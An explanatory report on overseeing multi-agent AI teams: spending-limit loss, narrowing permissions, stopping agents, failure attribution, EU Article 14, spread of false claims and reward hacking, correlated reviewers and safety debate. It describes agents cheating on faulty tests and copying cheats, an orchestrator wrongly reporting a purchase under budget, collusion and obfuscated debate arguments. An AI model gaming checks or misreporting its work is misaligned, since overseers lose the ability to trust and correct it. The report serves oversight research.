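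In all four arrangements, the builder can put an approval gate at the agents' tools. Weber also describes "guardrail agents", which check other agents' inputs and outputs and can block them. The builder can add guardrail agents to any arrangement without changing the rest of the design.

### How a spending limit gets lost

Suppose an office manager asks a team of agents to buy fifteen desks for no more than £6,000, including delivery and 20% VAT (sales tax). The team has an orchestrator, a researcher, a negotiator and a payer.

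1. The orchestrator gives the researcher the full instruction. The researcher recommends a supplier.
2. The orchestrator tells the negotiator which supplier to approach and that the budget is £6,000.
3. The negotiator agrees on £5,700 for the desks and £200 for delivery, before VAT. It reports a price of £5,900, within budget.
4. The orchestrator asks the payer to settle the invoice if it matches the agreement. The invoice is for £7,080, which is £5,900 plus VAT, so the payer sends the money.
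5. The orchestrator tells the manager that the desks are on their way and came in under budget.

The firm has overspent by £1,080, although the negotiator and the payer both acted reasonably on the messages they received. The condition about VAT disappeared in step 2, and no later step could recover it.

The risk of losing a condition grows with the number of handoffs. If handoffs are independent and each preserves the condition with probability p, it survives n of them with probability pⁿ. At 95% per handoff, it survives four about 81% of the time. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, uses the same formula for the reliability of a chain of agents, but warns that independence is unrealistic because later agents build on earlier mistakes.

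Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. They want agents to challenge a request that is allowed but ambiguous. For example, the negotiator could have asked whether the £6,000 included VAT. That would help, but agents seldom ask about constraints that nobody has mentioned to them, so the firm needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent asking.

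### Permissions that can only narrow

One safeguard is to attach the limit to the agents' permissions instead of relying on messages to carry it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent which passes on work should pass on only the permissions needed for that work. If P is the set of things an agent may do:

P(recipient) ⊆ P(sender)

The manager could authorise the orchestrator to spend up to £6,000 in total, on desks only, until Friday. The researcher would get access to catalogues but no money, the negotiator could exchange offers, and the payer could settle one invoice. A badly worded message could still confuse these agents, but it couldn't give them more authority.

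Money needs a further rule. If the orchestrator gives two payers a limit of £6,000 each, neither has more authority than the orchestrator, but together they can spend £12,000. The limits therefore have to add up:

sum of the recipients' limits ≤ what remains of the sender's limit

*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for agents' permissions, describes further restrictions, such as limiting how many times agents can pass a permission on or requiring several people to approve it. It also points out that permissions can narrow only if somebody has defined what counts as narrower. A limit of £5,000 is obviously narrower than one of £6,000, but whether a desk lamp falls under "desks" depends on the firm.

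Permissions can also record who is responsible. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that ties an agent to a human owner. In its example, the owner lets her agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period, after which the permission expires automatically.

Software outside the agents should enforce these limits. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks an agent into misusing its valid credentials. If the bank's software compares the invoice with the limit, it will refuse £7,080 even if the payer is convinced the payment is in order.

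Even so, a refusal at that stage comes too late, because the negotiator has already accepted the supplier's terms and the firm may owe the money whether or not the payment goes through. The first gate should therefore come before the negotiator accepts the offer, with another before the payment. The first gate is easy to miss because the negotiator accepts an offer by sending a message, which looks less like an action than a payment does.

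### A named person and a shared log

The firm should also name the person who approves each consequential action. Here the office manager could approve the offer. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent's acceptance is meaningful only if a company takes on that liability.

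A manager who has to approve a purchase from only the summary "fifteen desks, £5,900, within budget" is in what Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", there only to absorb the blame. The approval screen should instead show the original instruction next to the full price from the supplier's quote, both taken directly from the records.

A human manager needs a way to check what a team of agents did without relying on the orchestrator's account. This requires a shared log that records every message, tool call and permission, and that the agents can add to but not edit.

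A shared log is harder to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. If agent A hires agent B, and B hires agent C, B's company may not want A to know who its supplier is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, and that A should check how well B monitors C. The signature proves who wrote the report, but the report can still be wrong. For example, a negotiating agent that leaves VAT out of its total would mistakenly sign "within budget".

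### Checking each handoff against a contract

Elina's company develops Maat, software that checks each handoff before the next agent receives it. The firm writes a contract that sets out what the workflow is allowed to do, such as price limits, approved suppliers and tax rules. The software compares every handoff with this contract without using a language model, so the same handoff always gets the same verdict. In one demonstration, a pricing agent gave a 40% discount where the contract allowed 10%. The software blocked the handoff, but when the team ran without the check, it issued the invoice.

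Elina tested the software in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and their data contained planted errors. In insurance, for example, the software stopped a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed only €810.

The first version of the paper, from September 2026, reported better results in all six workflows. A later audit found that some of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever the software stopped a run early, even if nothing was wrong. Elina then read all 94 runs that the software had stopped. The software had caught a planted error in 45 runs and an unplanted error in 13, and in one run an agent had rightly asked for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

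The corrected results compare scores with and without the software. The column for selected runs leaves out runs that the software stopped without a verified error, and the last column counts those runs as failures.

| Workflow | Runs stopped | False alarms | Change in score, selected runs | Change in score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, from enquiry to invoice | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
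| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Mapping a company's processes | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The selected runs overstate the software's benefit because the selection removes most of its mistakes. For hospital triage, only 9 of 25 pairs of runs remain. Counting every unexplained stop as a failure understates the benefit, since a person could check a false alarm and let the work continue. The real benefit lies between these two estimates and depends on how quickly somebody responds. In ordinary work, where errors are rarer than in a test that plants them, false alarms would probably make up more than 37% of the stops.

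The false alarms came from ordinary software faults. In 22 cases, the software had carried over a warning state from earlier trials and become too strict. In eight, it treated a legitimately empty answer, such as for a patient with no allergies, as missing information. In four, it required a payout where the agents had correctly refused one. Elina fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but had not yet repeated the live trials.

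A fixed rule is predictable, but it can repeat the same mistake. If the contract for the desks limits the price before tax to £6,000, the software will let the £7,080 purchase through every time. Still, a firm can test a written rule on old invoices before relying on it, which is harder with the way an orchestrator summarises.

### Stopping the whole team

Suppose the manager notices the mistake just before the payment goes out and closes the orchestrator's window. That may achieve very little. The payer already has its instructions, the payment is in a queue, and the negotiator may have sent another supplier an offer that is still open. To stop the team, the software has to:

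1. prevent all the agents from starting new work, including any agents that they have created themselves;
2. cancel the team's permissions, so that the next attempt to use a tool fails;
3. cancel queued payments and messages, and withdraw open offers where possible;
4. record that a person stopped the task, so that no agent restarts it;
5. give the manager a list of what is finished, what is half finished and what nobody can undo.

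Cancelling permissions is more dependable than telling the agents to stop, because it works even if an agent never reads the message. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software do this automatically along the whole chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. The software needs a list of every agent that holds a permission. An orchestrator might have this list, but in a decentralized team there may be no agent that knows about all the others, so the list has to be kept elsewhere.

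The record that a person stopped the task matters because good teams are built to recover from failures. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend that another agent take over when one stops responding. An orchestrator may be unable to distinguish a payer that the manager has stopped from one that has crashed, and could appoint a new payer. The proposal reduces this danger by allowing automatic replacement only for reversible tasks. When an irreversible and important task fails, the system must stop it or call a human.

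Stopping everything at once can also do damage. If the team has paid a deposit but hasn't yet sent the delivery address, the firm could lose both the money and the desks. The firm should decide in advance which steps the agents may complete after a stop, and rehearse the stop on a test purchase.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Once the manager has stopped the team, somebody has to find out what went wrong. The payer sent the money, but the orchestrator dropped the condition about VAT. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a benchmark called Who&When. The goal is to find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

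Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ^(i,t) be the same run after somebody corrects the action of agent i at step t and the later steps change accordingly. A mistake is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

Either correcting the orchestrator's message in step 2 or having the negotiator ask about VAT in step 3 would have saved the purchase, so both mistakes are decisive. By convention, the benchmark attributes the failure to the orchestrator because its mistake came first, but the earliest mistake isn't always the best one to fix. A check on the final price might take less work than improving the summaries, and it would catch other errors too.

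The benchmark contains 184 records of failed runs from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per record, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the agent and step responsible for each failure. Models were best at naming the agent when shown the whole record, and were right 53.5% of the time on average. They were best at naming the step when shown one step at a time, but were right only 14.2% of the time.

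Liao, Zhai and colleagues reported much better results in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026). Their method starts from the wrong final answer and traces which earlier steps supplied its information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges which correction would have rescued the run. The table gives results for models that didn't know the correct answer to the task. The short records have at most 10 steps, and the long ones have up to 130.

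| Method | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole record | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Liao and colleagues beat the best earlier result for steps in the long records by 3.45 percentage points. That is a difference of only two of the 58 long records, which could easily be chance. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be chance.

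Better models have also helped. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models to find the mistake. In the long records, Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time, and Opus 4.8 named the right step 39% of the time. Judging by the percentages, the researchers appear to have used about half of the benchmark's records, so these figures don't show whether the models beat the method of Liao and colleagues. The best systems still name the wrong step in most long records.

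Some failures have more than one cause. If the negotiator had also ordered five desks too many, restoring the condition about VAT would still leave the firm with the wrong order. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors together, which methods that look for one decisive step can't capture. The cause may also be missing from the record. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) notes that many commercial models don't reveal their reasoning, so an error may happen there and become visible only later. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) warns that a model can score well on failure-attribution benchmarks by picking up on superficial clues, without tracing the error.

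Tools that automatically assign blame for failures are more useful for improving a team of agents than for judging a single case. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were often wrong about individual runs but correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across all the long records. A firm could use such a tool to decide which agent to repair first, but shouldn't use it to settle who pays for the £1,080.

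### Article 14 and chains of agents

In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of this oversight a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it safely.

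These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

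The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Buying desks is unlikely to count as one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that process and pay invoices as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. A team of agents could therefore spend a firm's money without Article 14 requiring a stop button.

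Where the article does apply, it is easiest to picture with one system and a reviewer who sees its output. With several agents, an employer's orchestrator might send job applications to one company's agent for ranking and then have another company's agent write to the candidates. The reviewer sees only a shortlist of five names from the orchestrator, so they can't notice odd behaviour in the full ranking. Each company may provide a way to oversee and stop its own agent, but stopping the ranking agent won't stop the other agent from sending the rejection letters already in its queue.

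Nannini and colleagues report a similar concern among legal scholars, who argue that the Act assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles for the companies involved. Agents that adapt and delegate to each other don't fit these assumptions well. But the Act regulates "AI systems" without prescribing how they are built, so a regulator could treat a whole team as one system, and the employer's reviewer would then need to be able to see and stop the whole team. This is workable when one company supplies every agent, but much harder when an orchestrator chooses outside agents during the task, because nobody can design oversight for a team whose members aren't known in advance.

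Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft was still a confidential working document in early 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. By October, according to the European Parliament, only the quality management standard had come out, and the others were still in development.

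The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and they can't determine what Article 14 requires. They could still help European firms if they lead to a common way for agents from different companies to pass on permissions and obey a stop command.

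## How errors and cheating spread among cooperating agents

The team that bought the desks lost a true condition about VAT. A false statement or a bad habit can also spread through a team until every agent has it, even if each agent would behave acceptably alone.

Suppose one agent in the accounts department reads an email announcing a supplier's new bank details and notes "new account, per supplier". The next agent writes "supplier confirmed new account", and another changes the details on file. No agent lied, but together they treated an unchecked email as confirmation from the supplier. An agent that doubts the email may also drop its objection because three others accept the new account. Bad habits spread too. If the payment software requires ticking a box marked "goods received", one agent may start ticking it without looking for a delivery record. Its invoices go through, the other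 agents notice, and soon they all do the same.

### When a false statement becomes a fact

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but false claim, that a data source had moved, and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in teams that included a reviewer or tester.

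In their model, each teammate that repeats the statement has a chance β of convincing an agent in each round. If k teammates repeat it, then:

chance of adopting it = 1 − (1 − β)^k

For decentralized teams, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37, so one teammate convinces an agent 37% of the time and three do so 75% of the time. The agent in effect treats three repetitions as three pieces of evidence, even if they all come from the same notice. The model also includes a chance that an agent later drops the statement, which was at most 2.5% per round in any arrangement.

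How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached 10% or 16% of it.

However, the planted notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it usually reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are worse, because a correction at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 1.0 at step 2. But this figure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise with any delay, even if agents accepted every correction immediately.

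### When the majority overrules the expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire or a crash landing on the Moon, a classic exercise for human groups. One agent in each team received the official experts' reasoning. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had 56% more error than the expert agent's own ranking in the yacht task and 79% more in the Moon task. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help (59% and 82%).

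The transcripts suggest that the agents tended to compromise. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon task. However, compromising also meant that one agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

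The exercise used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger ones on five sets of 100 exam-style questions. They reported that teams fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. Compared with their best single member, teams were only 0.5 to 2 points behind on four sets and 10.5 points behind on the other. When the researchers named the strongest agent for each question, teams beat their best member on four sets. With so few questions, small differences could be chance, but these teams evidently could make some use of an expert identified for them.

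A single agent may also hold the decisive fact without being an expert. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents held favoured the right one. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other Claude models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Better models can evidently overcome much of this problem, but even the Mythos 5 groups scored about 15 points below a single agent with all the facts.

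Conformity can also keep a large group in a position that few of its members would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent out of 50, told it what the others supported, and asked it to choose between positions A and B. Let m be the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B. The chance that the agent chooses A is then close to:

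P = ½ × (1 + tanh(c × (m + h)))

Here c is the strength of conformity, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and tanh is a curve that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. With the invented values c = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 8% of the time, and support for B can stay at about 94% even though every member leans towards A.

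The researchers tested about 100 pairs of positions, mostly on social and political questions. Based on the measured values, this kind of lock-in was possible for over 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with ChatGPT. The agents had no memory and were told only how many others held each view, without any arguments, so a real discussion might turn out differently.

### When a shortcut becomes the norm

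Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick it up from each other. The 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis fixed in advance, used about 20,000 agents running six commercial models.

The agents wrote programs, and one of the tests for each program expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated, for example by making its program return the wrong answer.

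When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams for three rounds and let them read their teammates' earlier code. The software labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures don't prove that agents copied each other. Cheats could also cluster within teams because teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. Vaid therefore prepared the record of earlier work and changed one feature at a time, keeping the model and the set of problems the same. The table shows the share of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

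| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is strong evidence that seeing the cheat caused the increase. GPT-5.6-luna, which ran about 80% of the agents in the study, often cheated even when the record contained no cheats. The cause seems to be one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 did.

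Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied one kind of cheat in 52% to 85% of its attempts after being shown code from a small model that had learned to cheat in training. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. A firm would have to test the particular model it plans to use.

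Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code still cheated. Vaid gives no figure for agents that saw no cheat, so it's unclear how much of the 34% was due to seeing one.

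The likely reason is that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. A rejected cheat no longer suggests that cheating is allowed, but its code still shows how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

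Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at only 12% when they posted warnings.

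These networks used two programming problems, and the spread happened on only one of them. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Hu and colleagues offer a formula that helps explain when cheating spreads. Suppose each agent sees k pieces of work that passed the tests, and a small share x of such work is cheating. The agent then has a chance of about k × x of seeing a cheat. If it copies a cheat with probability θ, and passes the tests honestly with probability u when it sees none, there will be about kθx new cheats for every u honest passes. In each round, the share of cheats is therefore multiplied by:

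R = k × θ / u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating dies out if agents can do the task honestly 80% of the time (R ≈ 0.6) and spreads if they can do it only 20% of the time (R = 2.5). So cheating should spread most on tasks that agents can't complete honestly. Vaid's problems are the extreme case, because honest work never passes. In most offices honest work can pass, but not when an agent must show a delivery record that doesn't exist.

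Vaid's study is also artificial in that all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments. But real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board, but they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's design avoids this problem because it doesn't let agents choose what they see.

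### Why more reviewers may not help

The obvious response is to add reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that all three miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If they always miss the same errors, they still miss 20%, and the firm has paid for two reviewers who add nothing. For cases in between, suppose the reviewers act as one in a share w of cases and independently in the rest. Then w is also the correlation between any two reviewers' mistakes, and all three miss:

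w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.8%

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391. With that correlation, the three reviewers would miss about 8.3% of errors, ten times as many as independent reviewers would.

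Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For n judges with average correlation φ:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges barely helps, because the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

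All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Kohli chose sentences that people often disagree about and counted the most common human answer as correct, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. Reviewers checking something with a clear answer, such as a sum, might share fewer mistakes, but a firm would most want a second opinion on unclear cases.

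Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same message. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six open models judged whether content was unsafe, first alone and then after reading messages from six invented peers. All six models judged "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when alone, then called it unsafe after the peers did. The table shows how often the models flagged harmless content.

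| What the reviewers had read | Average reviewer | Majority of the six |
|---|---|---|
| No peer messages | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who gave no opinion | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

A majority vote cancels out scattered mistakes but magnifies a mistake that most members make. Here it turned an 87.5% error rate into 100%. Reviewers followed 75% of their peers' pushes towards "unsafe" but only 17% of pushes towards "safe", so the panel missed hardly any more harmful content than before. Most of the models were small, and commercial models varied widely. GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 8% to 20% of harmless items, and GPT-4o-mini on 78% to 95%.

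### Containing the spread

Reviewers should record a first judgement before they see anyone else's. Hu and Qu's panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items in its first votes, and all of them in its votes after the misleading messages. Asking one of the models afterwards to think independently reversed only 44% of its changed verdicts. Agents still need to share facts that only one of them knows. A sensible compromise would be to share facts, such as a missing delivery record, but keep verdicts private until everyone has voted, though none of these studies tested this.

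A reviewer should also work separately from the agent that did the work. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they knew the code had passed the automated tests. As one cheat passed from agent to agent, the comments justifying it became more persuasive. The reviewer should therefore see the original instruction and the work, but not the worker's defence of the work or the test score. Even careful reviewers rejected some honest solutions, so somebody has to handle appeals.

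Using different models helps, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will make different mistakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running the same model independently gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop", and agents that similar are likely to share mistakes too. But Kohli's judges came from seven developers, and their mistakes still overlapped heavily. The correlation between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so testing candidate reviewers on old cases and choosing a pair that fails on different ones makes more sense than choosing by brand.

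A check against an outside fact can help even if every agent shares the same mistake. To check the new bank details, somebody can ring the supplier on the number already on file. For code, Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, although the study didn't try this. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording where each claim came from, which would show that three agents who agree all relied on the same email. Xie and colleagues built software that splits messages into single claims, blocks those that contradict confirmed facts, and looks up or marks the uncertain ones. It kept planted errors out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Such checks can raise false alarms, as Elina's did.

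Limiting which agents can communicate slows the spread, and the central agent needs the closest checking because its errors reach everyone. Starting new tasks with new agents also helps. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the figure was 39%. Limiting contact can also make deliberate collusion harder but can't rule it out, since Anthropic saw agents coordinate through public information alone.

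Finally, a person should read a random sample of the agents' raw work as well as the team's summary. An orchestrator that has accepted a false statement will repeat it in the summary, and the agents' agreement may make it more convincing. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), many studies find that people conform both to artificial agents and to other people, though the evidence is mixed. The sample has to be random because an orchestrator choosing the examples could accidentally leave out the bad ones.

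None of these experiments tested a human sampler, but the arithmetic is encouraging. If a share q of the work contains the problem, the chance that n random items include at least one example is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

When 30% of agents are cheating, as in Vaid's silent networks, a sample of ten items will include at least one instance of cheating 97% of the time. If only 1% of the work is bad, a sample of ten will include a bad item less than 10% of the time. Sampling therefore usually misses rare mistakes, but it is a good way to find one that has spread, provided the person opens the delivery records instead of only checking that the box is ticked.

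## Agents that compete: debate, rival reviews and markets

If one entry in a thousand is false, a person who checks ten at random will almost certainly miss it. An agent that gains by exposing another agent's mistakes has a reason to look for that entry and show it to a person. Rivalry might therefore let people oversee work far too large for them to check themselves. It can also make agents less honest, depending on what they have to do to win.

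### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is a way of training agents, so developers can use a trained agent's answers without holding a debate each time.

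Suppose a firm has 1,024 receipts that add up to £500,000. An agent called Alice counts receipt 700 as £1,900 instead of £900 and claims the total is £501,000. A rival agent called Bob disputes that total.

1. Alice has to give a total for each half, and claims £240,000 for receipts 1 to 512 and £261,000 for receipts 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £501,000.
2. Bob says that the second half is wrong.
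3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, and Bob again points to the wrong one.
4. They continue in this way, and the disputed part shrinks to 256 receipts, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.
5. After ten rounds, only receipt 700 is left. The judge looks at it, sees £900, and rules for Bob.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Alice can't hide the error, however she splits the receipts. If Alice's figures are all correct, every path ends at a correct receipt and Bob loses. The judge does ten small additions and reads one receipt. Doubling the number of receipts adds only one round, so about a million receipts would take 20.

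Debates about other questions also follow a single line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would choose Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply.

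### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues proved that optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. One problem in PSPACE is working out who wins a game of Go with a turn limit if both sides play perfectly. A judge who only checks one agent's solution can settle problems in NP, such as sudoku, where a finished solution is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

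In symbols, the answer to question q is "yes" if:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can respond with a statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer.

The judge can decide a debate by reading only a small part of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one alleged error. The judge checks only that step and the two values it depends on. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 13 bits for 1,024 steps. Ten of those bits identify the step, and the other three give its result and its two inputs.

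These results assume that both agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge applies the rules without error, and that the evidence at the end is genuine. If Alice can forge receipt 700, the judge will rule for the wrong side. Irving and colleagues call the theory an analogy, and say that the usefulness of debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Experiments are needed to find out whether that is true of real agents and human judges.

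### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the dispute about the receipts by adding up each half and seeing which one is wrong. The honest side can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

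Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice, although a quick test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but working out which one would be a big step towards finding the factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. If a false argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 random steps will miss the flaw 98% of the time and see only correct steps, just as in a true argument. This is a serious objection because the proof about PSPACE assumes unlimited computing power, which real agents lack.

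One reply is doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which an honest agent can always win with a feasible amount of computing. Its drawback, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is that the agents must write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. An agent that writes software, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that this written argument may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

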